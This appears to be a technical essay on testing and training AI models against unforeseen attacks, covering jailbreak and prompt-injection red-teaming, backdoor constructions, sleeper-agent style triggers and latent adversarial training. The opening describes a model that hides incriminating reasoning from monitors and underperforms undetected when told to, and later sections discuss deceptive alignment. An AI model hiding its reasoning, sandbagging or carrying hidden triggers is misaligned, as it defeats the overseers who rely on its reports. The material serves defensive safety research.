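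However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. When told to perform badly on purpose without being noticed, it could escape detection. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and OpenAI does not attribute the change to adversarial training. Still, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would raise fewer alarms whether misconduct had become rarer or better hidden. The developer should therefore also judge the model's actions without reading its explanations, for instance by comparing the contents of the disk before and after each job.

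Planting a trigger is a more direct check. The developer could train a copy of the file assistant to delete a folder whenever a secret phrase appears, then put that copy through the usual adversarial training, run by people who do not know the phrase. If the copy still deletes folders when the phrase appears, but the attackers can no longer make it fail, the training has hidden the fault, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*. If the behaviour disappears, that is encouraging, but a fault that arose naturally during months of training might be harder to remove than one planted in a few hours.

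## Testing against attacks nobody planned for

Suppose the developer has trained the file assistant against instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and a stranger then sends the user an archive containing a folder whose name is an instruction. Adversarial training minimises harm over S, the set of changes the attacker may make, and does not reward good behaviour outside S. The assistant may have learned to ignore every instruction that doesn't come from its user, or only those in emails and web pages. Both lessons would score equally well in training, so the developer can distinguish them only by testing the assistant with an attack from outside S.

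### Robust to one change, open to another

Researchers first measured this problem on images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier against an attacker that could change every pixel slightly. The classifier got 91.4% of images right under that attack, but only 0.2% when the attacker could instead rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

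Training on both attacks helped a great deal. The new classifier got 89.6% right under pixel changes and 85.6% under rotations and shifts, though one trained only on rotations and shifts got 94.6% right under those. Training on more attacks also takes more computation, in proportion to their number.

Tramèr and Boneh tested classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 against two kinds of attack. One limits how much each pixel can change. The other limits the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. A classifier trained against the per-pixel attack got 71.0% of pictures right when facing that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either. Training against both raised accuracy in the second case to 61.1%.

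Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is unavoidable for a simple artificial task. In a version with illustrative numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.02 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weak features are nearly useless individually, but their sum averages 200 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

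An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can't flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum by 400, which is enough to reverse it. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum by only 2. A classifier could resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the sum.

The classifier cannot resist both attacks. One attack lowers every weak feature of a +1 example by 0.04. The strong feature is still usually +1, but the weak ones now average −0.02. The other attack flips the strong feature of a −1 example, which produces exactly the same distribution, although the right answer is the opposite. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing. Real images are much more complicated, so the proof does not show that every pair of attacks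 conflicts in this way.

Training a model against two attacks separately doesn't guarantee protection against their combination either. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a weaker rotation and shift with a weaker pixel change. The digit classifier trained on both attacks got 83.8% right when the attacker had to choose one, but only 62.6% when the attacker could mix them.

### A benchmark of withheld attacks

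Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark that tests defences against attacks they were not trained on. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight attacks and proposed six of the attacks as the test. One of the six warps the picture, and others add artificial fog or snow. In each case, the attacker optimises the distortion to cause a mistake.

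Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each classifier with the best they could obtain by training on the attack itself. For attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies of classifiers trained on A).

A score near 100 means a classifier withstands an unfamiliar attack about as well as one trained on that attack. The table shows results for classifiers trained on changes limited per pixel, on changes limited in overall size (the square root of the summed squares), and on both.

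| Trained against | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score, per-pixel attack | Average score, six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel changes up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall size up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, up to 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

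Training therefore carried over only partly to attacks not used in training. Past a certain point, harder training on per-pixel changes raised the classifiers' scores against those changes but lowered them against other attacks. A researcher who tested only with per-pixel changes would have picked a classifier that was worse against the other attacks. Training on two kinds of change used twice the computation and added 0.2 points to the best average.

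AugMix, which mixes random harmless alterations into the training pictures, raised another classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without using any attacks. The gain was much smaller than adversarial training's, but accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall.

### From one message to a conversation

Defences for language models tend to cover only the attacks their designers tested. In 2024 these were mostly automated, single-message attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences through an ordinary chat window, using as many messages as they liked.

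Each person had 30 minutes per harmful request. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all rated it as one. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded.

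| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT (latent adversarial training) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (its developers' own test) | – | 70.4% |

The automated attacks were also a poor guide to which defence was strongest. Cygnet had withstood them better than RR, but people broke Cygnet more often than RR. Their successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average.

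Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gap, because the comparison changed two things at once, using people instead of programs and conversations instead of single messages. A later experiment helps separate the two. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to attack GPT-4.1. With one message, their larger attacker succeeded on 79.5% of requests from a standard benchmark and a smaller one on 69.5%. With up to five messages, the rates were 91.0% and 84.5%. Conversation therefore seems to help programs too, though the five-message attackers had also had more training. The remaining difference in Li's results presumably reflects human inventiveness, or the weakness of the six programs.

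Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained a defender alongside an attacker that used single-message attacks. Attacks on the standard benchmark then succeeded 4.7% of the time, down from 18.8%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect the attacker used too narrow a range of tricks to prepare the defender for DAN.

*CommandSans* (2025) describes a filter that cleans untrusted text before an AI agent reads it. Its designers gave expert attackers the source code and withheld only the model's weights. The experts found two distinct strategies that worked, one of which exploited the way the filter splits text into tokens. The designers then retrained the filter with random characters and tags. The retrained filter stopped all the variants that had succeeded, but finding any third strategy would take another round with new experts.

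### Withholding whole families

Developers often split a collection of attacks at random, train on one part and test on the other. If the collection consists of 1,000 forged administrator messages, the test part also contains only forged administrator messages, so a good result doesn't show whether the assistant resists attacks that use folder names. In a more demanding test, the developer sorts the attacks into families and withholds one family from training. With five families, the developer trains five copies of the assistant, withholding a different family from each, and attacks each copy with the family it has not seen.

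Following Kang and colleagues, the developer can compare each result with that of a copy trained on all five attack families. If the assistant resists 60% of folder-name attacks without having trained on them, and the copy resists 90%, training on the other families has produced about two-thirds of the resistance that direct training would.

The test depends on how the developer divides attacks into families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this design for a detector of attempts to extract a system's confidential instructions. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from withheld families, with no false alarms. It generalised very well across four published attacks, but all four have the same goal, so they may differ little in the features the detector uses. The developer of the file assistant should withhold the family that differs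 most from the rest as well as the most convenient one.

The number of test prompts can be equally misleading. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the prompts in a published set of suffix attacks made the same underlying request and varied mainly in the suffix. The paper's replacement set contains 850 different requests.

A withheld family of attacks is still one the developer knows about. To find others, the developer needs attackers who took no part in building the assistant and have not seen the list of attacks already tried. They can be told how the defence works, as the experts who attacked CommandSans were, as long as they don't start from the developer's own ideas. Li and colleagues kept their own red-teamers from seeing one another's attempts.

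The developer should also log every successful attack with its date, its family and the hours spent. The log shows how long it has been since a new family appeared, and it allows a rough forecast of whether the next success will belong to a new one. The chance of that is about equal to the share of logged successes whose family has appeared exactly once, according to a formula developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If the log holds 120 successes and six families have appeared once each, the chance is about 6/120, or 5%.

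The formula assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A hundred more runs of the same program could bring the estimate close to zero, yet a newcomer with a different approach could still quickly find a new family. The log should therefore also record when a new kind of attacker last tried.

### What coverage scores leave out

Developers measure the breadth of a search in three main ways, all of which depend on someone's choice of what counts as a difference.

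A taxonomy lists kinds of harm or kinds of trick, and the developer counts how many the search has tried. The categories are easy to understand, but an attack that combines several tricks usually gets only one label, as in Li and colleagues' data. Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack would also have fallen between two categories that the classifier had already covered.

Diversity scores measure how varied a set of attacks is without sorting them into fixed categories. A language model converts each attack into a vector, and the score is the average distance between vectors. But the score can be high for attacks that use the same trick in different words, and low for attacks that read almost alike but exploit different weaknesses. It also depends on length, because the vectors of longer texts tend to be closer together.

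Quality-diversity search builds variety into the search. In one version, MAP-Elites, people choose a few ways attacks can vary and use them as the dimensions of a grid. Rainbow Teaming applied this method to language models. For the file assistant, the rows might be places to hide text and the columns pretexts, such as an urgent deadline or a fake error. The program keeps the best attack found for each cell, so a strong forged error message in an email cannot displace a weaker one in a calendar entry. However, even a full grid would contain no attack split across two emails unless someone had added a row for it.

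Evolutionary programs can also group attacks by similarity instead of using a grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested four ways of forming such groups, with ten runs of 2,000 attempts for each. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied under all four. One similarity measure grouped prompts on unrelated topics together. More groups did not reliably mean more varied successful prompts, so the number of groups is a poor measure of coverage.

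The instructions given to attackers limit the test before any of these scores apply. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length and how precisely they named the harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and had a language model carry out 22,500 attacks, changing only the instructions and the target.

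Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered. But it is hard to dispute that attackers told to look for deleted files will rarely report leaked ones.

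### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to lose variety as it improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this step by step in three training runs, each with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender that was also learning. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava then compared the average distance between attacks on the same request with the distance before training:

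diversity retained = (sum of average distances now) / (sum of average distances at the start).

By the end, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Meanwhile, their first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% of requests to between 58% and 81%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the attackers improve and missed the loss of diversity.

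Before training, the few successful attacks mostly asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list. By the last updates, 63% of successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. The narrowing varied between runs, with this approach accounting for 79% of the final successes in one run and only 32% in another. Part of the measured loss of diversity came from attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the diversity remained.

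The reward offers a likely explanation. The attacker writes 16 attacks on a request, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforces each attack in proportion to

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 work, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same score whether its trick is new or shared with the other three. A style that works slightly more often therefore becomes more common, and rarer styles get fewer chances to improve. If all 16 work, every score is zero and nothing pushes the attacker back towards variety. Tava did not test this explanation with a different reward or try any remedy. The automated judge may also have favoured fictional framings.

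Bullwinkel and colleagues, who had reported the loss of diversity earlier in 2026, tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of words unpredictable. One improved diversity slightly but was difficult to tune, and the other stabilised the word choice without changing the dominant strategy. They propose rewarding new strategies instead, because an attacker can tell the same kind of story in many different words.

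*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) comes closer to that by adding a reward for attacks that differ from a reference set. The attacker did slightly worse on the kinds of goal it had trained on but better on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks became more varied. This is the most encouraging of these results, but the method is fragile, and training collapsed completely with the settings that had worked best without the extra reward. The reward also relies on the same kind of distance as the diversity scores, so an attacker could in principle earn it by rewording attacks. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red against many different defenders.

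### How far broad training carries

There is a reasonable argument that language models should generalise better than the image classifiers did. Rando and colleagues describe a view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem, because a classifier must give every label when it is correct, whereas a language model only has to avoid a certain behaviour in every context. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the two attacks made opposite answers correct for the same input. A language model does not similarly have to give dangerous instructions in order to resist another jailbreak.

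*AttentionSwitch* (2026) supports this view. It trained a defence on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak text, and the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Training on three families, including human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes, raised the average to 96.6%. The defence seems to have learned to recognise the harmful request itself, whatever surrounds it. GPT-5.6 also resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in each set that OpenAI had withheld.

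The file assistant's case is harder in one respect because, unlike a plainly harmful request, a request to delete a file is often legitimate. The assistant has to work out who asked for the deletion, and attackers can keep inventing new ways to disguise that.

The opposing view is that each success only shifts the problem to the next family of attacks. Tests with people support this, since skilled newcomers broke every defence in Li and colleagues' study and found two ways past CommandSans. But some protection does carry over. Adversarial training more than tripled the average score on Kang and colleagues' withheld attacks, and blocking one strategy can leave attackers with fewer options or ones that take more effort.

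Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between average and worst-case results. Suppose the assistant resists 99% of attacks from 19 new families and none from a twentieth. Its average of 94% is good evidence that its training generalised, but a stranger who knows the twentieth family can delete files at will. The developer should therefore report the result for the worst withheld family alongside the average.

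## Searching descriptions and internal states when the input cannot be built

Even the worst withheld family consists of attacks that somebody knew how to write. A model could fail only on inputs that nobody can write yet, in which case no attacker will find the failure.

### Conditions that are easy to check but hard to meet

Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published its two prime factors. Suppose the file assistant multiplies any two large numbers it comes across and wipes the disk if the product is RSA-2048. The check takes a fraction of a second, but an attacker would have to factor the number to trigger the wipe, and even a full understanding of how the assistant works doesn't help with that. Adversarial training therefore never penalises the behaviour.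 If someone later publishes the factors, the assistant will wipe the disk when it reads them in a user's files.

Any other condition would work if recognising an input that meets it is much easier than producing one. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger also considered a model that fails when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was an open problem in 2019, so an attacker could not have shown that a proof existed, whereas RSA-2048 certainly has factors. Such a model could pass every adversarial test until someone found a proof, then fail when a user uploaded it.

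A model that fails only when its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2030 would also be hard to catch. The date alone wouldn't be convincing, and nobody can write four years of news that hasn't happened yet.

### Backdoors that no test can find

These are thought experiments, but cryptographers have proved that someone who controls a model's training can build something similar on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that only it can use, so that it can get any application approved.

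Their first construction uses digital signatures, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The company adds this check to the classifier, which treats most of the application as the message and a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives its usual answer. The company can sell customers the right digits. Without the secret key, a bank with the classifier's full code still cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing other customers' doctored applications does not help the bank make a new one.

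The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

A careful reader of the code might still notice the checking procedure, because this construction does not hide it. A second construction does, for a much simpler kind of model. The classifier's answer is the sign of

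w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors g₁ to gₘ at random and trains only the weights w. The dishonest company draws the vectors so that adding a secret vector k to the input x shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and so changes the classification. Anyone who could efficiently tell these vectors from honestly drawn ones, even with all the weights and training data, could solve lattice problems on which post-quantum encryption relies. This backdoor is easier to steal, though, because anyone who sees an input both before and after doctoring can work out k.

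The result also limits what robustness proofs can achieve. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so it cannot certify the backdoored classifier as robust. If it runs efficiently, it cannot certify the honest classifier either, because its verdicts would then distinguish the two classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that they can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. Even a developer who found a failing input could not train such a network to behave better, though they would notice that training had no effect.

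All of this requires a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately. The proofs don't show that honest training on ordinary data ever produces one. Goldwasser and colleagues call the hidden construction a proof of concept because in practice developers train all of a network's layers after the random start, which might remove the backdoor.

Later constructions cover more realistic networks. Course slides from MIT describe one that works for networks of any depth but requires a random first layer that compresses the input. For language models, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor in 2024 by compiling cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They call it unelicitable because even a defender who has the weights cannot feasibly trigger it.

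### Backdoors learned from examples

In most work on language-model backdoors, the attacker instead poisons the training data, adding examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever some secret condition holds. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples cannot hide the condition as well as Draguns and colleagues did.

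The proof uses the attacker's training program, which turns m labelled examples into a model that recognises the condition. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises it about equally well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple condition, the model had to misbehave when the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models classified about 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models about 85% to 93%. Under the hard condition, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models classified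 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly.

The defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not automatically provide them. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing tool for reconstructing triggers supplied good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings, though the defender usually needed about three times as many. For sets of ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

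This is reassuring about backdoors that outsiders plant through data, but it does not resolve Christiano's example, where the defender may know the condition and still be unable to build an input that meets it. A capable model might also learn the condition without any labelled examples, since its training data covers RSA-2048 and it can multiply.

Even if nobody can produce the trigger in advance, a developer might still detect it when it arrives as an input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and three colleagues study this as a game. The attacker alters a function's behaviour on one randomly chosen input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the altered function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender can win efficiently whenever functions of that type can be learned efficiently from examples,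 and in some cases even when they can't. For general programs of moderate size, no efficient defender can win if the attacker can obfuscate the program, scrambling it so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why ARC, an alignment group, studies this game. A model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later resembles a function with a backdoor. ARC acknowledges that the proofs' usefulness depends on how strong the analogy is. One difference is that the attacker in the game chooses the function directly, whereas a training process would have to arrive at the obfuscated program by adjusting weights.

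*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The method relies on structure in the correct answers. For example, if the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of x, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The developer can pick r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither question is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. The method wouldn't work for a decision like whether to delete a file, which has no such structure.

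### Describing an input instead of building it

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which trains against such conditions in advance by letting the attacker describe an input it cannot build. The description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "an email that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges what the assistant would do with such an email, and training penalises the assistant if the overseer concludes that it would wipe the disk.

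Christiano set two conditions for choosing which pseudo-inputs to allow:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the attacker must be able to find one easily.

The conditions are in tension because allowing more descriptions makes the attacker's job easier, but any model would fail under some descriptions. "An input that makes the assistant wipe the disk" describes a failure by definition, so a model penalised for it could never improve. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions of what an input contains, but not of how the model reacts to it.

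Hubinger found this restriction hard to draw precisely and replaced it with probabilities. For each description α, the overseer estimates

P(α is true of an input in real use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

This product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model behaves unacceptably on it, so it can never exceed the overall probability of unacceptable behaviour. The attacker looks for the description with the largest product, and that product becomes the model's penalty.

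Suppose the overseer thinks that 1 job in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the assistant would then wipe the disk 90% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9 in a million. Emails that mention deletion might turn up in 1 job in 100 but lead to a wrong deletion in only 1 in 100,000 of those jobs, which gives 0.1 in a million. The attacker would submit the RSA-2048 case because its product is larger. A far-fetched situation automatically gets a low penalty because the overseer thinks it is so unlikely to occur.

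The attacker may now submit "an input that makes the assistant wipe the disk", but it gains nothing by doing so, because the second probability is then 1 and the first is the overall risk that the overseer was supposed to estimate. Hubinger points out that the overseer could skip the attacker and estimate the overall risk directly. But keeping the attacker lets the developer require descriptions in a form that the overseer can check, and train the attacker separately by rewarding it for descriptions that the overseer rates as dangerous.

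### An overseer that can read the model

The overseer cannot test the assistant on an email that contains the factors, because nobody can write one. Instead, it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger's overseer is an "amplified" version of the model itself, such as a person who can ask the model many questions and has tools for inspecting it.

Hubinger gives two reasons why the task may be manageable. The overseer needs to consider only conditions the model might check, because a condition the model cannot test cannot affect its behaviour. And an overseer built from the model should have at least as much information about those conditions as the model does. Christiano adds that a malign failure uses the model's intelligence, and training develops intelligence only in parts of the network that do something during training, so the part that would misbehave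 must also be active on training data, where an inspector could examine it.

Both arguments are weaker for a model that has not yet thought of misbehaving. Hubinger describes a model that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The overseer would find no check for RSA-2048 or anything similar, because the model has not come up with one yet.

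Building the overseer out of the model creates what Hubinger calls the recursion problem. If the assistant is secretly waiting to wipe disks, a version of it may lie about that when it serves as the overseer. One remedy is to use an older copy that the developer already trusts. If a copy can reliably check its successors for the next 1,000 training steps, the developer can pause training before that limit and have the copy examine the latest version. If that version has gone wrong, a binary search of about ten checks can find the step where the problem began, provided the problem persisted once it appeared. The developer can then retrain from just before that step.

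Even a trustworthy overseer faces the oversight problem, which is how to turn a bad model into a good one. Hubinger breaks this down into four requirements:

1. When the overseer puts the risk below some level, the true risk is below that level.
2. If the true risk is higher, some description would convince the overseer of it.
3. The attacker can find that description without too much difficulty.
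4. Training can find a good model whose low risk the overseer is able to confirm.

Hubinger regards the last requirement as the most critical. An overseer can meet the others partly by treating any model it does not understand as risky, but it would then also reject every good model it does not understand. The scheme therefore depends on models that are both competitive and unusually easy to understand.

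Training against the overseer's verdict may also make the model harder to read. Christiano warns that many rounds of such training could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He thinks a developer who finds one potential catastrophe this way should consider it a near miss and rethink the project unless there is strong reason to trust the inspection tools.

### Attacking internal states

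Researchers have built a simpler relaxation, latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the model's internal activations. It needs no written descriptions and no overseer. Anthropic explored internal states in a similar way when it weakened the patterns associated with being tested, but for evaluation rather than training.

Split the model into early layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and later layers g, which turn the activations into an answer. Let y be the answer the developer wants and L the model's loss on that answer. The objective is

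min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y) ], with the length of δ at most ε.

As before, θ stands for the model's weights. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the attacker adds δ to the activations. Because activations are continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient without rounding the result to a real token, a step that makes gradient attacks on text so slow.

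Suppose a file assistant has a single internal signal that is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear. As the signal rises, the later layers become more likely to make the assistant wipe the disk. Although an attacker can never raise the signal by writing emails, one who edits activations can raise it directly and see that the assistant wipes the disk. Training can then break the link between the signal and the wiping.

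The version in most recent use is targeted, meaning that the attacker pushes the model towards a particular bad answer instead of merely away from a good one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings of one implementation, in which a training step goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer and a harmless answer.
2. Add a change δ to the activations at four points, the input embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24.
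3. Adjust δ 16 times by projected gradient descent, so that the harmful answer becomes more likely and the harmless one less likely. Shrink δ whenever its length exceeds 6.
4. With δ in place, take four gradient steps on a small set of added weights to make the harmless answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. With a limit of 6 and a state of 4,096 numbers, the attacker can change every number by about 0.09, or a single number by 6.

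### What latent training achieved in 2024

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight triggers in an image classifier, then trained it on clean pictures while attacking either the pixels or the activations. They measured the trade-off each method offered between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Attacking the activations improved the trade-off 68% more than attacking the pixels did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for triggers consisting of a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers made of natural features in the pictures, and about 1% for a text classifier trained on Redwood's injury data.

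Casper and colleagues also found that in some settings adversarial training, latent or not, made a language model respond more strongly to a planted trigger. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would have had no way to notice this.

The targeted version did much better on language models. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) worked with five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a secret password appeared. Without using the passwords, they changed the models' activations to make harmful answers more likely and trained the models to prefer harmless answers despite these changes. A separate model scored the results, giving harmful answers low scores.

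With one of the passwords present, the average score was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after the same training without latent attacks, and 2.7 after training with them. For the password whose effect was hardest to remove, the three scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. The model trained with latent attacks scored 3.9 when that password was absent, so the password probably still had some effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their results support a narrower claim. The developer did not need to know the trigger, but did need a rough idea of the bad behaviour to give the attacker a target. The triggers were also ordinary strings rather than cryptographic puzzles, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

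The same study tested jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table combines latent attacks with attacks on the input embeddings, so the improvement may not come entirely from the latent attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
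| AutoPrompt (optimised text) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, though its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method generally matched or beat training against GCG suffixes while using over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

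These figures overstated the models' safety. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves broke the Llama-3 model by hand, presenting a harmful question as curiosity about a history lesson. Li and colleagues also found that a model with latent adversarial training withstood automated attacks far better than human ones.

Another experiment suggests that the training hides some abilities without removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining recovered about 75% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without latent attacks, and about 60% in models trained to forget with them.

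### Making it cheaper and less specific

Work in 2026 has dealt mainly with the amount of training data needed and with side effects. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises the standard method for needing more than 150,000 examples and sometimes making a model much less useful. The paper proposes training on personality statements instead. The attacker changes the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement about itself, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing (*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, 2026). *Latent Personality Alignment* reports comparable robustness to attacks with about a thousandth as many examples.

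The training examples never mention the harms, which partly answers the objection that a developer has to know the bad behaviour in advance. But making a model more careful in general might do little to stop it from following a specific hidden rule, such as wiping a disk when it sees a certain string of digits.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for both the attack and the defense, and reports a better balance between robustness and efficiency. This reduction matters because a developer may have to run latent training many times to find good settings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the results depend on the choice of data, layers and ε.

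### States that no input can produce

An attacker who edits activations may create a state that no email, file or conversation could cause. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, because the early layers do not map inputs onto every possible pattern of activations. Some of what the attacker finds is therefore irrelevant to real use. Kezins and colleagues had the same difficulty with the holes they found in guardrail classifiers.

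For training, this is partly an advantage. Nobody can build an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, so an attacker restricted to states it can reach through real inputs would still miss the problem. Training on an impossible state does no harm if the model can easily behave well in it, which is Christiano's first condition for pseudo-inputs. Casper and colleagues also keep each activation within the range seen in the current batch of ordinary examples, which makes very unrealistic states less likely.

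The objection is much stronger when a changed state would justify the behaviour. Suppose the file assistant has an internal signal for "the user has confirmed this deletion". If an attacker switches that signal on, the assistant will delete the folder, as it should when a user has confirmed. Training against this would teach the assistant to ignore confirmations. The developer would have to exclude such signals from the attack, which requires knowing where they are, or target a behaviour that is wrong whatever the assistant believes. Providing instructions for making a weapon is an easier case, because no plausible change of belief about the user's request should make the model do it.

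A failure that appears only under latent attack is therefore worth investigating, but it does not prove that the assistant can fail in use. Casper and colleagues use latent attacks to prepare the model for inputs they cannot foresee. They do not treat a failure under such an attack as a security hole in itself, because their threat model does not include an attacker with access to the activations.

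### Failures outside the bound

The attack also covers only states within a distance ε of those that the training inputs produce. Suppose wiping the disk requires 100 internal signals to rise by 1 each. That change has a length of √100, or 10, so an attack with ε set to 6 would miss it. Raising ε enough lets the attack find the failure but also adds many more irrelevant states, and training on those can make the model less useful.

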